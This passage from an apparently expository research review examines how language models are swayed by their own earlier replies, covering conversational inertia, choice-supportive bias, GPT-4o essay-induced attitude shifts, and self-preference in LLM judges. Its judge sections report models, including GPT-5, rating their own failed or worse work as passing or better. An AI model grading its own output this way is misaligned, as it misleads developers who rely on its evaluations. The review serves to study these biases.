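Changing all the replies at once doesn't show which ones mattered, so in a second experiment Li and colleagues replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. They repeated this for every reply except the last in 237 runs.

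In 63.7% of these runs, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average across the runs, replacing a reply improved the score at 31.5% of the tested positions, left it unchanged at 57.6% and lowered it at 10.8%. A reply's distance from the final request had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found a related pattern in maze agents given planted histories. The agents imitated whatever moves they saw at the start, including a pointless loop to the right and back. Trimming the history to recent moves did not break the loop, presumably because those moves already contained it.

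The 63.7% figure greatly overstates how often harmful replies occur in general, because Li and colleagues chose runs that had gone wrong. The 237 came from the 977 runs, out of 2,989, that qualified. For the pass-or-fail tasks, a run qualified if the model had solved the task when given it whole but failed when given it in pieces. Its score was therefore 0, so a replacement could only raise it or leave it unchanged.

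All the harmful replacements came from the other 80 runs, which involved captions and summaries with graded scores that could fall. The 10.8% is an average over all 237 runs, so about 32% of the replacements in those 80 must have lowered the score, though sometimes only slightly.

Luck also inflates the figure. Some of the chosen runs had failed by chance and might have succeeded on another try with the history untouched. Each run had about six replies to replace, and every replacement gave the model another try. Suppose each try had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck alone. The probability of at least one success in six would be

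$$1-0.9^6\approx 0.47$$

In the experiment, 48.4% of the pass-or-fail runs had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. Luck probably doesn't explain all of this, because when Li and colleagues repeated the replacement with the largest effect twice in each of 60 runs, in 43 of them the result was the same all three times.

The 0.027 from the full set is therefore a better estimate of the general effect than any result from the 237 chosen runs. A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, but their average effect on the final score is small because most replies make no difference to it and the few that do can either help or hurt.

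### Finding the reply that caused the failure

If only a few replies do harm, it makes sense to delete just those. Li and colleagues could identify them only by rerunning each conversation and scoring the result. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for finding them as soon as the user rejects an answer.

Their method works on a list of what the assistant has concluded from each exchange. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it suggests from then on will be wrong, but when the user rejects one, the rejection doesn't reveal which entry is at fault. The method goes through all the flights $x$ that the user might want and gives each a weight $b(x)$, which is higher if the flight conflicts with fewer entries. It then scores each entry $i$:

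$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,\bigl[1-\tilde{\ell}_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if the entry allows the flight and 0 if the entry excludes it, so the score is the total weight of the excluded flights. If evening flights have 80% of the weight, "before 6 p.m." scores 0.8. The program deletes entries with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

Morosini and colleagues tested this in games of 20 Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B both asking the questions and playing the user. After a first wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8 more turns to find the answer, compared with 20 if it checked its most recent entries first and 42 if it started over. In a version with planted misreadings, always deleting the top suspect without checking took 30 turns, compared with 10 for the mixed approach.

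Morosini and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B pick out its own faulty entries. Recovery took 41% fewer turns when the formula chose them instead. They suggest that whatever led the model to misread the user may also make it worse at finding the resulting errors. But they didn't test a second model of similar ability on the same entries, so a model may be no worse at finding its own mistakes than at finding another's. The formula also had the advantage of a complete list of what the user could want. It needs such a list, which a guessing game or a booking system can supply but most conversations can't.

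## Consistency with answers already given

One reason a model might overlook its own mistake is that it leans towards answers it has already given. *Consistency* here means that a model's later judgment is closer to its first answer than it would have been if the model hadn't seen that answer.

A model may repeat an answer for reasons other than consistency with what it said before. It may copy the earlier answer without working on the question again, as it might repeat any other phrase in its context. It may also have good grounds for the answer and reach it again the same way. A model that names Paris as the capital of France twice would have named it the second time even without seeing its first answer. Consistency also differs from a model's tendency to rate its own writing above other texts, which appears when it grades several texts side by side.

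To separate consistency from justified confidence, an experimenter has to know what the model would say if it had never answered before. The experimenter can find out by deleting the answer from the context and asking again. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they just said.

### The same question twice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, did this with geography questions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and was right about three times out of four.

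The researchers then gave the model a short chat that contained the same question, its first answer in an assistant turn, and a new message from the user. In half of the trials, they replaced the first answer with "xx" and told the model so. The new message also reported the answer of an adviser, supposedly another language model with the same training data. The researchers invented this adviser and varied whether it agreed, disagreed or gave a blank answer. They also varied its stated accuracy from 50%, which is chance with two options, to 100%. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

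Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. Kumaran and colleagues call this tendency to keep a visible answer *choice-supportive bias*, a term psychologists use for people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

Nearly all the changes came from trials with a disagreeing adviser. Gemma never changed a visible answer in any other trial, so the 13.1% is the 39.2% averaged over the three kinds of advice. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser's was blank, the model switched about 12% of the time. Much of this switching was chance, because sampling an unsure model again sometimes gives the other option. Showing the first answer eliminated these changes.

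Three other models showed the same bias. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, got harder questions that brought their accuracy down to Gemma's level.

| Model | Fewer changes with the answer visible, all advice | Changed a hidden answer when the adviser disagreed | Changed a visible answer when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
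| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o switched to a disagreeing adviser's answer almost as often when its own earlier answer was visible as when it was hidden. Most of its bias toward keeping visible answers came from trials in which the adviser gave no answer. In those trials, it changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones.

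### Was the extra confidence justified?

Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence, the probability the model gave to its first choice. They rescaled these probabilities to match how often the model was right. Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer raised its final confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the effect of the advice.

Higher confidence is reasonable if the model has learned something. The researchers therefore compared Gemma with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The observer starts with the model's own confidence $c$ in its first choice. If an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the observer's confidence becomes

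$$c'=\frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a)+(1-c)\,a}$$

Suppose a model choosing between two options has confidence $c=0.8$ in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a=0.7$ disagrees. The model's confidence in that answer should fall to 0.63. If the adviser gives no answer, it should stay at 0.8. Seeing its own first answer shouldn't change it either, because the model drew that answer from its own probabilities, so it adds no information about the city.

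When the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma's final confidence was within 0.001 of the observer's on average if its first answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high if that answer was visible. The two prompts are worded differently, so the first answer could count as a weak second opinion, but that would hardly justify an increase of 0.21.

The comparison is harder to interpret for GPT-4o. With a blank adviser, its confidence was 0.14 too high when its answer was visible and 0.15 too low when its answer was hidden. Being told that "xx" had replaced its answer apparently made the model less confident. About half of the gap between the two conditions may therefore come from hiding the answer rather than showing it.

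### Copying

Even so, a model could keep its first answer by copying it without rereading the question. To test this, the researchers switched to a task the model could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials they put the wrong answer in its assistant turn. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%.

The model must therefore have reread the question. But in about a quarter of the trials, averaged over all kinds of advice, it also kept an answer it would never have given. Copying could matter more in the latitude questions, where the model was often unsure.

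Another possible explanation was that a model relies more on its context than on its training, so a first answer in the context would outweigh its knowledge of geography, whoever had given the answer. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. The model changed 17.2% of first answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, so the bias was about as strong as before.

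### An answer credited to another model

These controls don't show whether the source of the answer matters, so Kumaran and colleagues reran the latitude test and told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is the best evidence so far for the second premise, that a model's earlier text influences it partly because the text is its own. The model had given the first answer, and that answer apparently stayed in the assistant turn, since the new wording was in the later user message. The effect disappeared when only the stated authorship changed.

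Gemma became more confident when it saw its own earlier answer, but gave no visible weight to the same answer under another model's name. A Bayesian observer would do the opposite. Its own earlier answer gives it no new information, but another model's answer is a second opinion, and a model of similar size is probably right more often than not.

However, the new message changed more than the name. It also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and then gave an exact accuracy for the adviser. The original message had no such warning about the model's own answer. A model might disregard any answer with such a warning, including its own. The new message also changed the task from reconsidering an answer to correcting someone else's. A fairer comparison would attach the same warning to both answers.

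### Overreacting to disagreement

Models also give too much weight to disagreement, so they are not simply stubborn. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's. In the example above, the observer's confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.63. A fall 2.58 times as large would take the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would favor the other option. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose only 1.10 times as far as the ideal observer's.

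The confidence levels at which Gemma switched show the same thing. The observer abandons its answer when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so it should switch below 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for advisers who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96, and abruptly stopped switching above those levels. It followed the 50% adviser this often even though the user's message described 50% as random chance.

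The overreaction remained when the answer was visible. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, the researchers found that Gemma's confidence still fell twice as far as it should. In the Gemma models, the boost and the overreaction roughly cancelled out. With a visible answer and a disagreeing adviser, the 12-billion-parameter model ended 0.09 above the observer's confidence and the 27-billion-parameter model 0.01 above. GPT-4o ended 0.25 below it.

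Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models defer to people's views, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. But a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement, which Gemma hardly did.

The pattern extends beyond geography. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice, and whether its answer was visible. The same model closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on math problems.

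### From one question to a different one

In these trials the model answered the same question twice. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested whether an answer also affects the model's answer to a different question about the same thing. The study covered 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, of which three were base models and 19 were post-trained.

Armstrong chose 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of four groups of subjects. The chess questions included whether it is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. In the system prompt, Armstrong asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Each conversation then had a first question, an answer in the assistant turn that Armstrong had set to "Yes" or "No", and a second question about the same subject. The two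 versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so any difference in the model's answer to the second question had to come from it.

Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". If $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ is the log-odds on the second question after a first "Yes", and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ the log-odds on it after a first "No", the *coupling* between the two questions is

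$$\kappa=\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}}$$

A positive coupling means that a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely. A shift of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% but raises 99% only to 99.6%. The post-trained models assigned at least 99% probability to their second answer in about two thirds of the pairs, so a shift in log-odds often changed the probability little. The average change in probability was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models.

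The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, where the change averaged 71 points and every pair had a positive coupling. The model seems to be copying the word it has just seen rather than keeping its answers consistent.

### One direction inside the network

Armstrong also looked inside the models for the mechanism behind the effect. For each token, a network keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which each layer updates. This list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Subtracting the point after "No" from the point after "Yes" gives a direction, which Armstrong calls the question's *commitment direction*. Questions with more similar commitment directions tended to be more strongly coupled, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

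Averaging these directions over many questions gave one shared direction per model. Armstrong then removed it by editing the numbers $h$ at each position in a range of layers:

$$h \leftarrow h-\bigl((h\cdot u)-m\bigr)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the shared direction, with length 1, and $m$ is the average of $h\cdot u$ over ordinary text. The edit sets the component of $h$ along $u$ to $m$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. After the edit, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, while removing a random direction instead left at least 75%.

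The study does not show that the direction is the network's record of its own commitments. Every first answer was in an assistant turn, so it is unknown whether a user's "Yes" would produce the same direction. The direction also affects a model's answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in the context. In the mildest version of the edit, which left the first token unchanged, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of such questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no.

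### When the shift reverses

In 15 of the 19 post-trained models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a first "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" less likely. Some of these reversals are consistent, because coupling measures whether the words match, and a consistent view can require opposite words. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable, and someone who thinks politicians are honest may be less inclined to call them overpaid.

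The meaning of the questions cannot explain everything, though, because the share of positive pairs also changes with a model's training and system prompt. The table shows this share for the models Armstrong compared by training or by system prompt. The assistant prompt described the model as a helpful assistant and still asked for one-word answers.

| Model | Base model, survey prompt | Post-trained model, survey prompt | Post-trained model, assistant prompt |
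|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% (same base model) | 12% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 19% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | not tested | 47% | 49% |

All three base models became less likely to follow a "Yes" with another "Yes" after post-training. Armstrong traced part of this change to how the models respond to the shared direction. If a model simply repeats itself, pushing it along this direction by a fixed amount should make "Yes" more likely. The push made "Yes" less likely on 0% to 21% of questions in the base models and on 14% to 49% in their post-trained versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release from the same base model as Qwen3-4B, it did so on 96% of questions.

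Changing the system prompt made little difference in four of the six models tested with both prompts, if a rise of 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B counts as little. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it reversed the first answer's effect on the next. The share of positive pairs rose from 12% to 81% with the same questions and the same first answer. One word from the model's own turn can therefore push the next answer either way, depending on the identity the system prompt gives the model.

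Armstrong imposed the first answers, which makes the comparison exact. Each question had a "Yes" version and a "No" version, so in one of them the model's turn contained the answer it was less likely to give. Armstrong lists the use of imposed answers as a limitation and notes that answers the model generates itself may work differently. The study is strong evidence for the first premise, since one word in an earlier turn changes answers to other questions. It does not test the second premise, because it does not compare the effect of an answer in the model's own turn with the effect of an answer from someone else.

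### Essays about Putin

An essay contains arguments that a one-word answer lacks, so a model that has written an essay might later lean towards its conclusion. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this on GPT-4o with a method from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their views.

In the human experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion, and afterwards their opinion often moves towards the essay. The shift is larger, or only happens, if they believe they chose to write it. Someone told to write the essay by a boss can attribute it to the order, but a volunteer has to reconcile it with their beliefs.

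GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. In one version, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the other, they gave it a nominal choice, saying it could choose freely but that they already had more essays of one kind and the other kind would be more useful. They ran each combination of essay and instruction 150 times, for 900 runs in all.

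The researchers then told GPT-4o to ignore the previous task and give its "true perceptions", and it rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales.

The ratings still followed the essays. The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Comparison | No choice | Nominal choice |
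|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin and control essay | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Essay against Putin and control essay | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Essay for and essay against Putin | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Lehr and colleagues point out that experiments on people do not produce effects this large. That comparison is misleading, because people differ from one another in ways that 150 runs of the same model do not. Less variation means a smaller standard deviation, which makes $d$ larger because it is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

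The difference between the two columns is more informative. The nominal choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions. Without a choice, an essay for Putin raised the ratings 0.95 above the control on the study's standardized scale, and an essay against him lowered them by 0.81. With a choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether the effect of choice arose because GPT-4o wrote better, and so more persuasive, essays when it seemed to have a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely reduced the effect.

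The researchers concede that favorable text in the context may make later text more favorable, whatever its source. This could explain why ratings shifted even when the model had no choice about writing the essay, which is unusual in experiments on people. But they argue that this mechanism should not depend on whether the model had a choice. They therefore conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a sense of self, but stress that the results are not evidence of consciousness and may be a kind of mimicry.

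The argument has a gap because the two instructions differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The version with a choice also mentions both kinds of essay, explains which one the researchers need and presents the task as a favor, and any of these could change the ratings. Lehr and colleagues ruled out differences in the essays, but not a direct effect of the instructions on the ratings.

### The critics and the reply

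The paper's title used "cognitive consistency" in the preprint and "cognitive dissonance" in the journal version. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the results can be explained without a sense of self.

Their main evidence comes from three reruns of the paper's first and smaller experiment, in which every essay came with a nominal choice. They varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or received it in a user's message. One rerun used the ChatGPT website, another used OpenAI's API, and the third put the whole exchange in a single message, with labels attributing the essay to the model or the user. In all three, the ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

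This shows that an essay's tone can affect GPT-4o's ratings even when the model did not write the essay or appear to have written it. The shift could still be larger when the model did write the essay. Testing that requires comparing the sizes of the shifts, but the commentary argues only from the presence of an effect in every condition. The reruns also left out the version without a choice, so they can't be used to explain why choice made the shift larger.

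Cummins and colleagues make a more general argument against explaining the choice effect in terms of a self. They argue that any effect in a language model comes from its context, and that small changes in a prompt can alter the output in unexpected ways, so they see no reason to treat the choice effect differently. This is a fair reply to the claim about a self, but it does not settle whether the model treats its own text differently, because the context can contain cues about who wrote what.

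They also deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from a user's. A test by Kumaran and colleagues that credited the first answer to another model suggests otherwise, at least for Gemma when the prompt names an author.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treat the model as human. They repeat that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

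On the second premise, the original study shows that wording about choice affects how far an essay shifts the ratings. It does not show that authorship matters, because GPT-4o wrote every essay. The commentary shows that the basic shift does not depend on authorship. An experiment to test whether authorship adds anything would have to present the same essay as the model's own and as the user's, each with and without the wording about choice, and compare the sizes of the four shifts.

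The essays and the latitude answers may also give different results because they contain different amounts of information. An essay full of praise for Putin gives a model plenty to continue from, whoever wrote it. The letter "b" conveys only that someone chose it, so its influence may depend much more on who that was.

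## Preference for text the model wrote itself

Developers often use a language model, called a *judge*, to grade model outputs, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some of those outputs may be the judge's own. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text from other sources, and *self-recognition* is the ability to tell its own text from other text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined both terms without assuming that a model has any concept of itself. They noted that a judge could have one without the other. For instance, it might favor its own summaries without being able to tell which ones it wrote.

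A model acting as a judge usually receives the texts in a user's message, without the authors' names, so it can tell who wrote them only from their wording and content. An agent that loads an old memory note is in much the same position, because the note no longer sits in an assistant turn.

### Measuring self-preference

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one. To test self-recognition, the experimenter asks instead which of the two the judge wrote. Panickssery and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, so the strength of a preference for text A over text B was

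$$\frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the texts, and averaged the results. Without this step the results would have meant little, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

In scoring, the judge rates one text at a time, for example from 1 to 5. The matching test of self-recognition is a yes-or-no question about whether the judge wrote the text. The order of the texts can't affect the rating, but the judge has nothing to compare the text with, and all three models were worse at recognizing their own summaries this way.

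The simplest statistic is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own text. If all the texts were equally good, an unbiased judge would have a win rate of 50%. A higher rate may reflect bias, or the judge's texts may be better.

Claude Opus 5 is an example. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. An answer at rank $r$ beats $8-r$ of its seven rivals, so the win rate is

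$$\frac{8-r}{7}$$

Opus therefore gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04. The other seven judges gave them an average rank of about 2.01, which corresponds to a win rate of 86%. Opus's win rate under its own judging was 49 points above 50%. The other judges' rankings account for 36 of those points, so only about 14 are specific to Opus as a judge.

### Do judges favor text because they recognize it?

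Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles from two datasets that included human-written summaries. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it beside another. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from the human ones. When shown one summary at a time, GPT-4 tended to deny having written it, regardless of who wrote it, while the other two models tended to claim every summary as their own.

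The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their self-preference rose too. Across all versions of the models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition accuracy.

They gave three reasons for thinking that recognition was the cause:

- Quality did not seem to explain the link. A model might recognize its summaries because they were better, and prefer them for the same reason. But judges did not generally prefer the trained models' summaries to the original models' summaries, so the training had not made the summaries better.
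- Training in general did not seem to explain it either. The researchers trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length or number of vowels, and these versions fell on the same line.
- Labels could move the preference. When the researchers named the author of each summary but swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own name on it. This happened in only one of the two collections, and Llama 2 showed no clear change in either.

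The researchers conceded that a correlation could not prove that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. The training is also a problem because it taught the models to name their own summary whenever they saw two, and they may have kept doing so when asked which one was better. The control tasks can't rule this out, because they did not teach that habit.

The habit cannot fully explain the preference, since GPT-3.5 already tended to prefer the summaries it identified as its own before any additional training (a rank correlation of 0.41 in one collection). But a judge that claimed the better summary as its own would produce the same correlation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found something similar with other prompts, where their models did not consistently recognize their own answers and instead picked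 the one that seemed best.

Later tests of whether models can explicitly recognize their own text have had conflicting results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below the study's 90% baseline. The models with high accuracy mostly got it by almost always answering no. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B succeeded on several kinds of text, while the base model did poorly. A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to identify it, as G. and Lindsey found when they measured models' certainty about each next token.

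### Do judges favor text because it is familiar?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability by *perplexity*, which for a reply of $n$ tokens to a prompt $c$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

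If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because the model tends to choose high-probability tokens.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had compared replies from two models and voted for one. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as a judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the others had a slight bias against their own replies.

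In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 gave the list immediately. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

The researchers could also calculate perplexity for six small open models. Four of them preferred the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. At the same relative perplexity, those four were also about as likely to choose their own reply as another model's. This supports the familiarity explanation, but the test left out GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable.

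Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because a judge's own text is usually also predictable to it. A good test would compare the judge's own text with text by another author that is equally predictable to the judge. If the judge still preferred its own, familiarity could not be the whole explanation. If the preference disappeared, there would be no need to assume recognition. A second test would hold predictability fixed and compare texts the judge recognizes as its own with texts it doesn't.

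Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran approximate versions of both tests. On a programming benchmark, they ran each program to see which tests it failed, then measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with its own programs.

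Among the quarter of programs the judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.88 for programs the judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On a medical benchmark, the ratio in the most predictable quarter was only 1.03.

The programming results only weakly favor recognition. A quarter of the programs covers a wide range of perplexities, so a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable among them. The comparison of recognized and unrecognized programs also did not control for perplexity. Finally, a judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if it mistakes that program for a correct one.

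A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the program. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. Some of that gap is probably because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But the ratio was still between 5 and 12 when the researchers compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time and used only tests that both had failed. Repeating a misunderstanding could produce such a ratio even if GPT-5 had no preference for its own writing.

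### Quality and shared mistakes

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) accounted for answer quality by using questions with checkable answers. (This is not the Chen team that traced wrong answers to a model's earlier replies.) They had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Self-preference counted as legitimate if the judge's own answer was right and the other wrong, and as harmful in the reverse case.

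Models that were better at the tasks preferred their own answers more often and judged more accurately. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer to a math problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

But when that model was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer on 86% of the math problems and 73% of the factual questions. Strong models had fewer such cases because they made fewer mistakes. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and judges trained to write long reasoning chose them least often.

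Even the 86% does not show that ownership matters. A model that gets a math problem wrong may well find the same wrong answer convincing when another model gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's worse answer with a worse answer from another model. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the same better one, the part of its preference that depends on having written the answer is

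$$\Delta s = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

They reran four earlier studies in this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the worse answer came from another model, and the remaining 10.4% did not. The table gives some of the results, and its third column is the difference between the other two figures.

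| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, factual questions | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

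The average hides large differences, and larger models generally kept more of their preference than smaller ones. Some figures depend on very few cases because strong models are seldom wrong. The Qwen2.5 math result, for example, comes from 20 problems.

Even though GPT-4 was the best at recognizing its own summaries in the 2024 study, in the rerun it voted for the worse summary less often when it had written that summary than when another model had. GPT-3.5 did the same. These results depend on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were worse.

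Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways, and the judge may prefer its own because it is more persuasive. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise. So agreement with the conclusion can't fully explain the remaining preference, but recognition or familiarity still could.

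### Current models

Ansari and colleagues had different judges rank the same answers, unlike Roytburg and colleagues, who changed the answer and kept the judge the same. Each of Ansari's eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table's last column is calculated from the previous two, since each place in the ranking is worth a seventh of the win rate.

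| Model | Win rate when it judges itself | Places gained by judging itself | Win rate with the other seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | 20% |
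| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate than Opus but a self-preference three times as large. The Qwen models had modest win rates, but they too ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. If judges favored answers because they believed they had written them, we would expect the effect to grow, unless they had already recognized their own answers without the names.

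Changing the judge controls for answer quality but not for the judge's standards. A model presumably writes the kind of medical answer it considers good and applies the same standards when ranking answers. It would then favor its own answer even if it neither recognized it nor found its wording familiar. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no human ranking to show which model's standards were better.

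Other recent studies find that judges do not always favor their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own text, nine favored other text, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own text.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 supplied sentences, and all ten then rated the selections without knowing who had made them. The choices still differed by model, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

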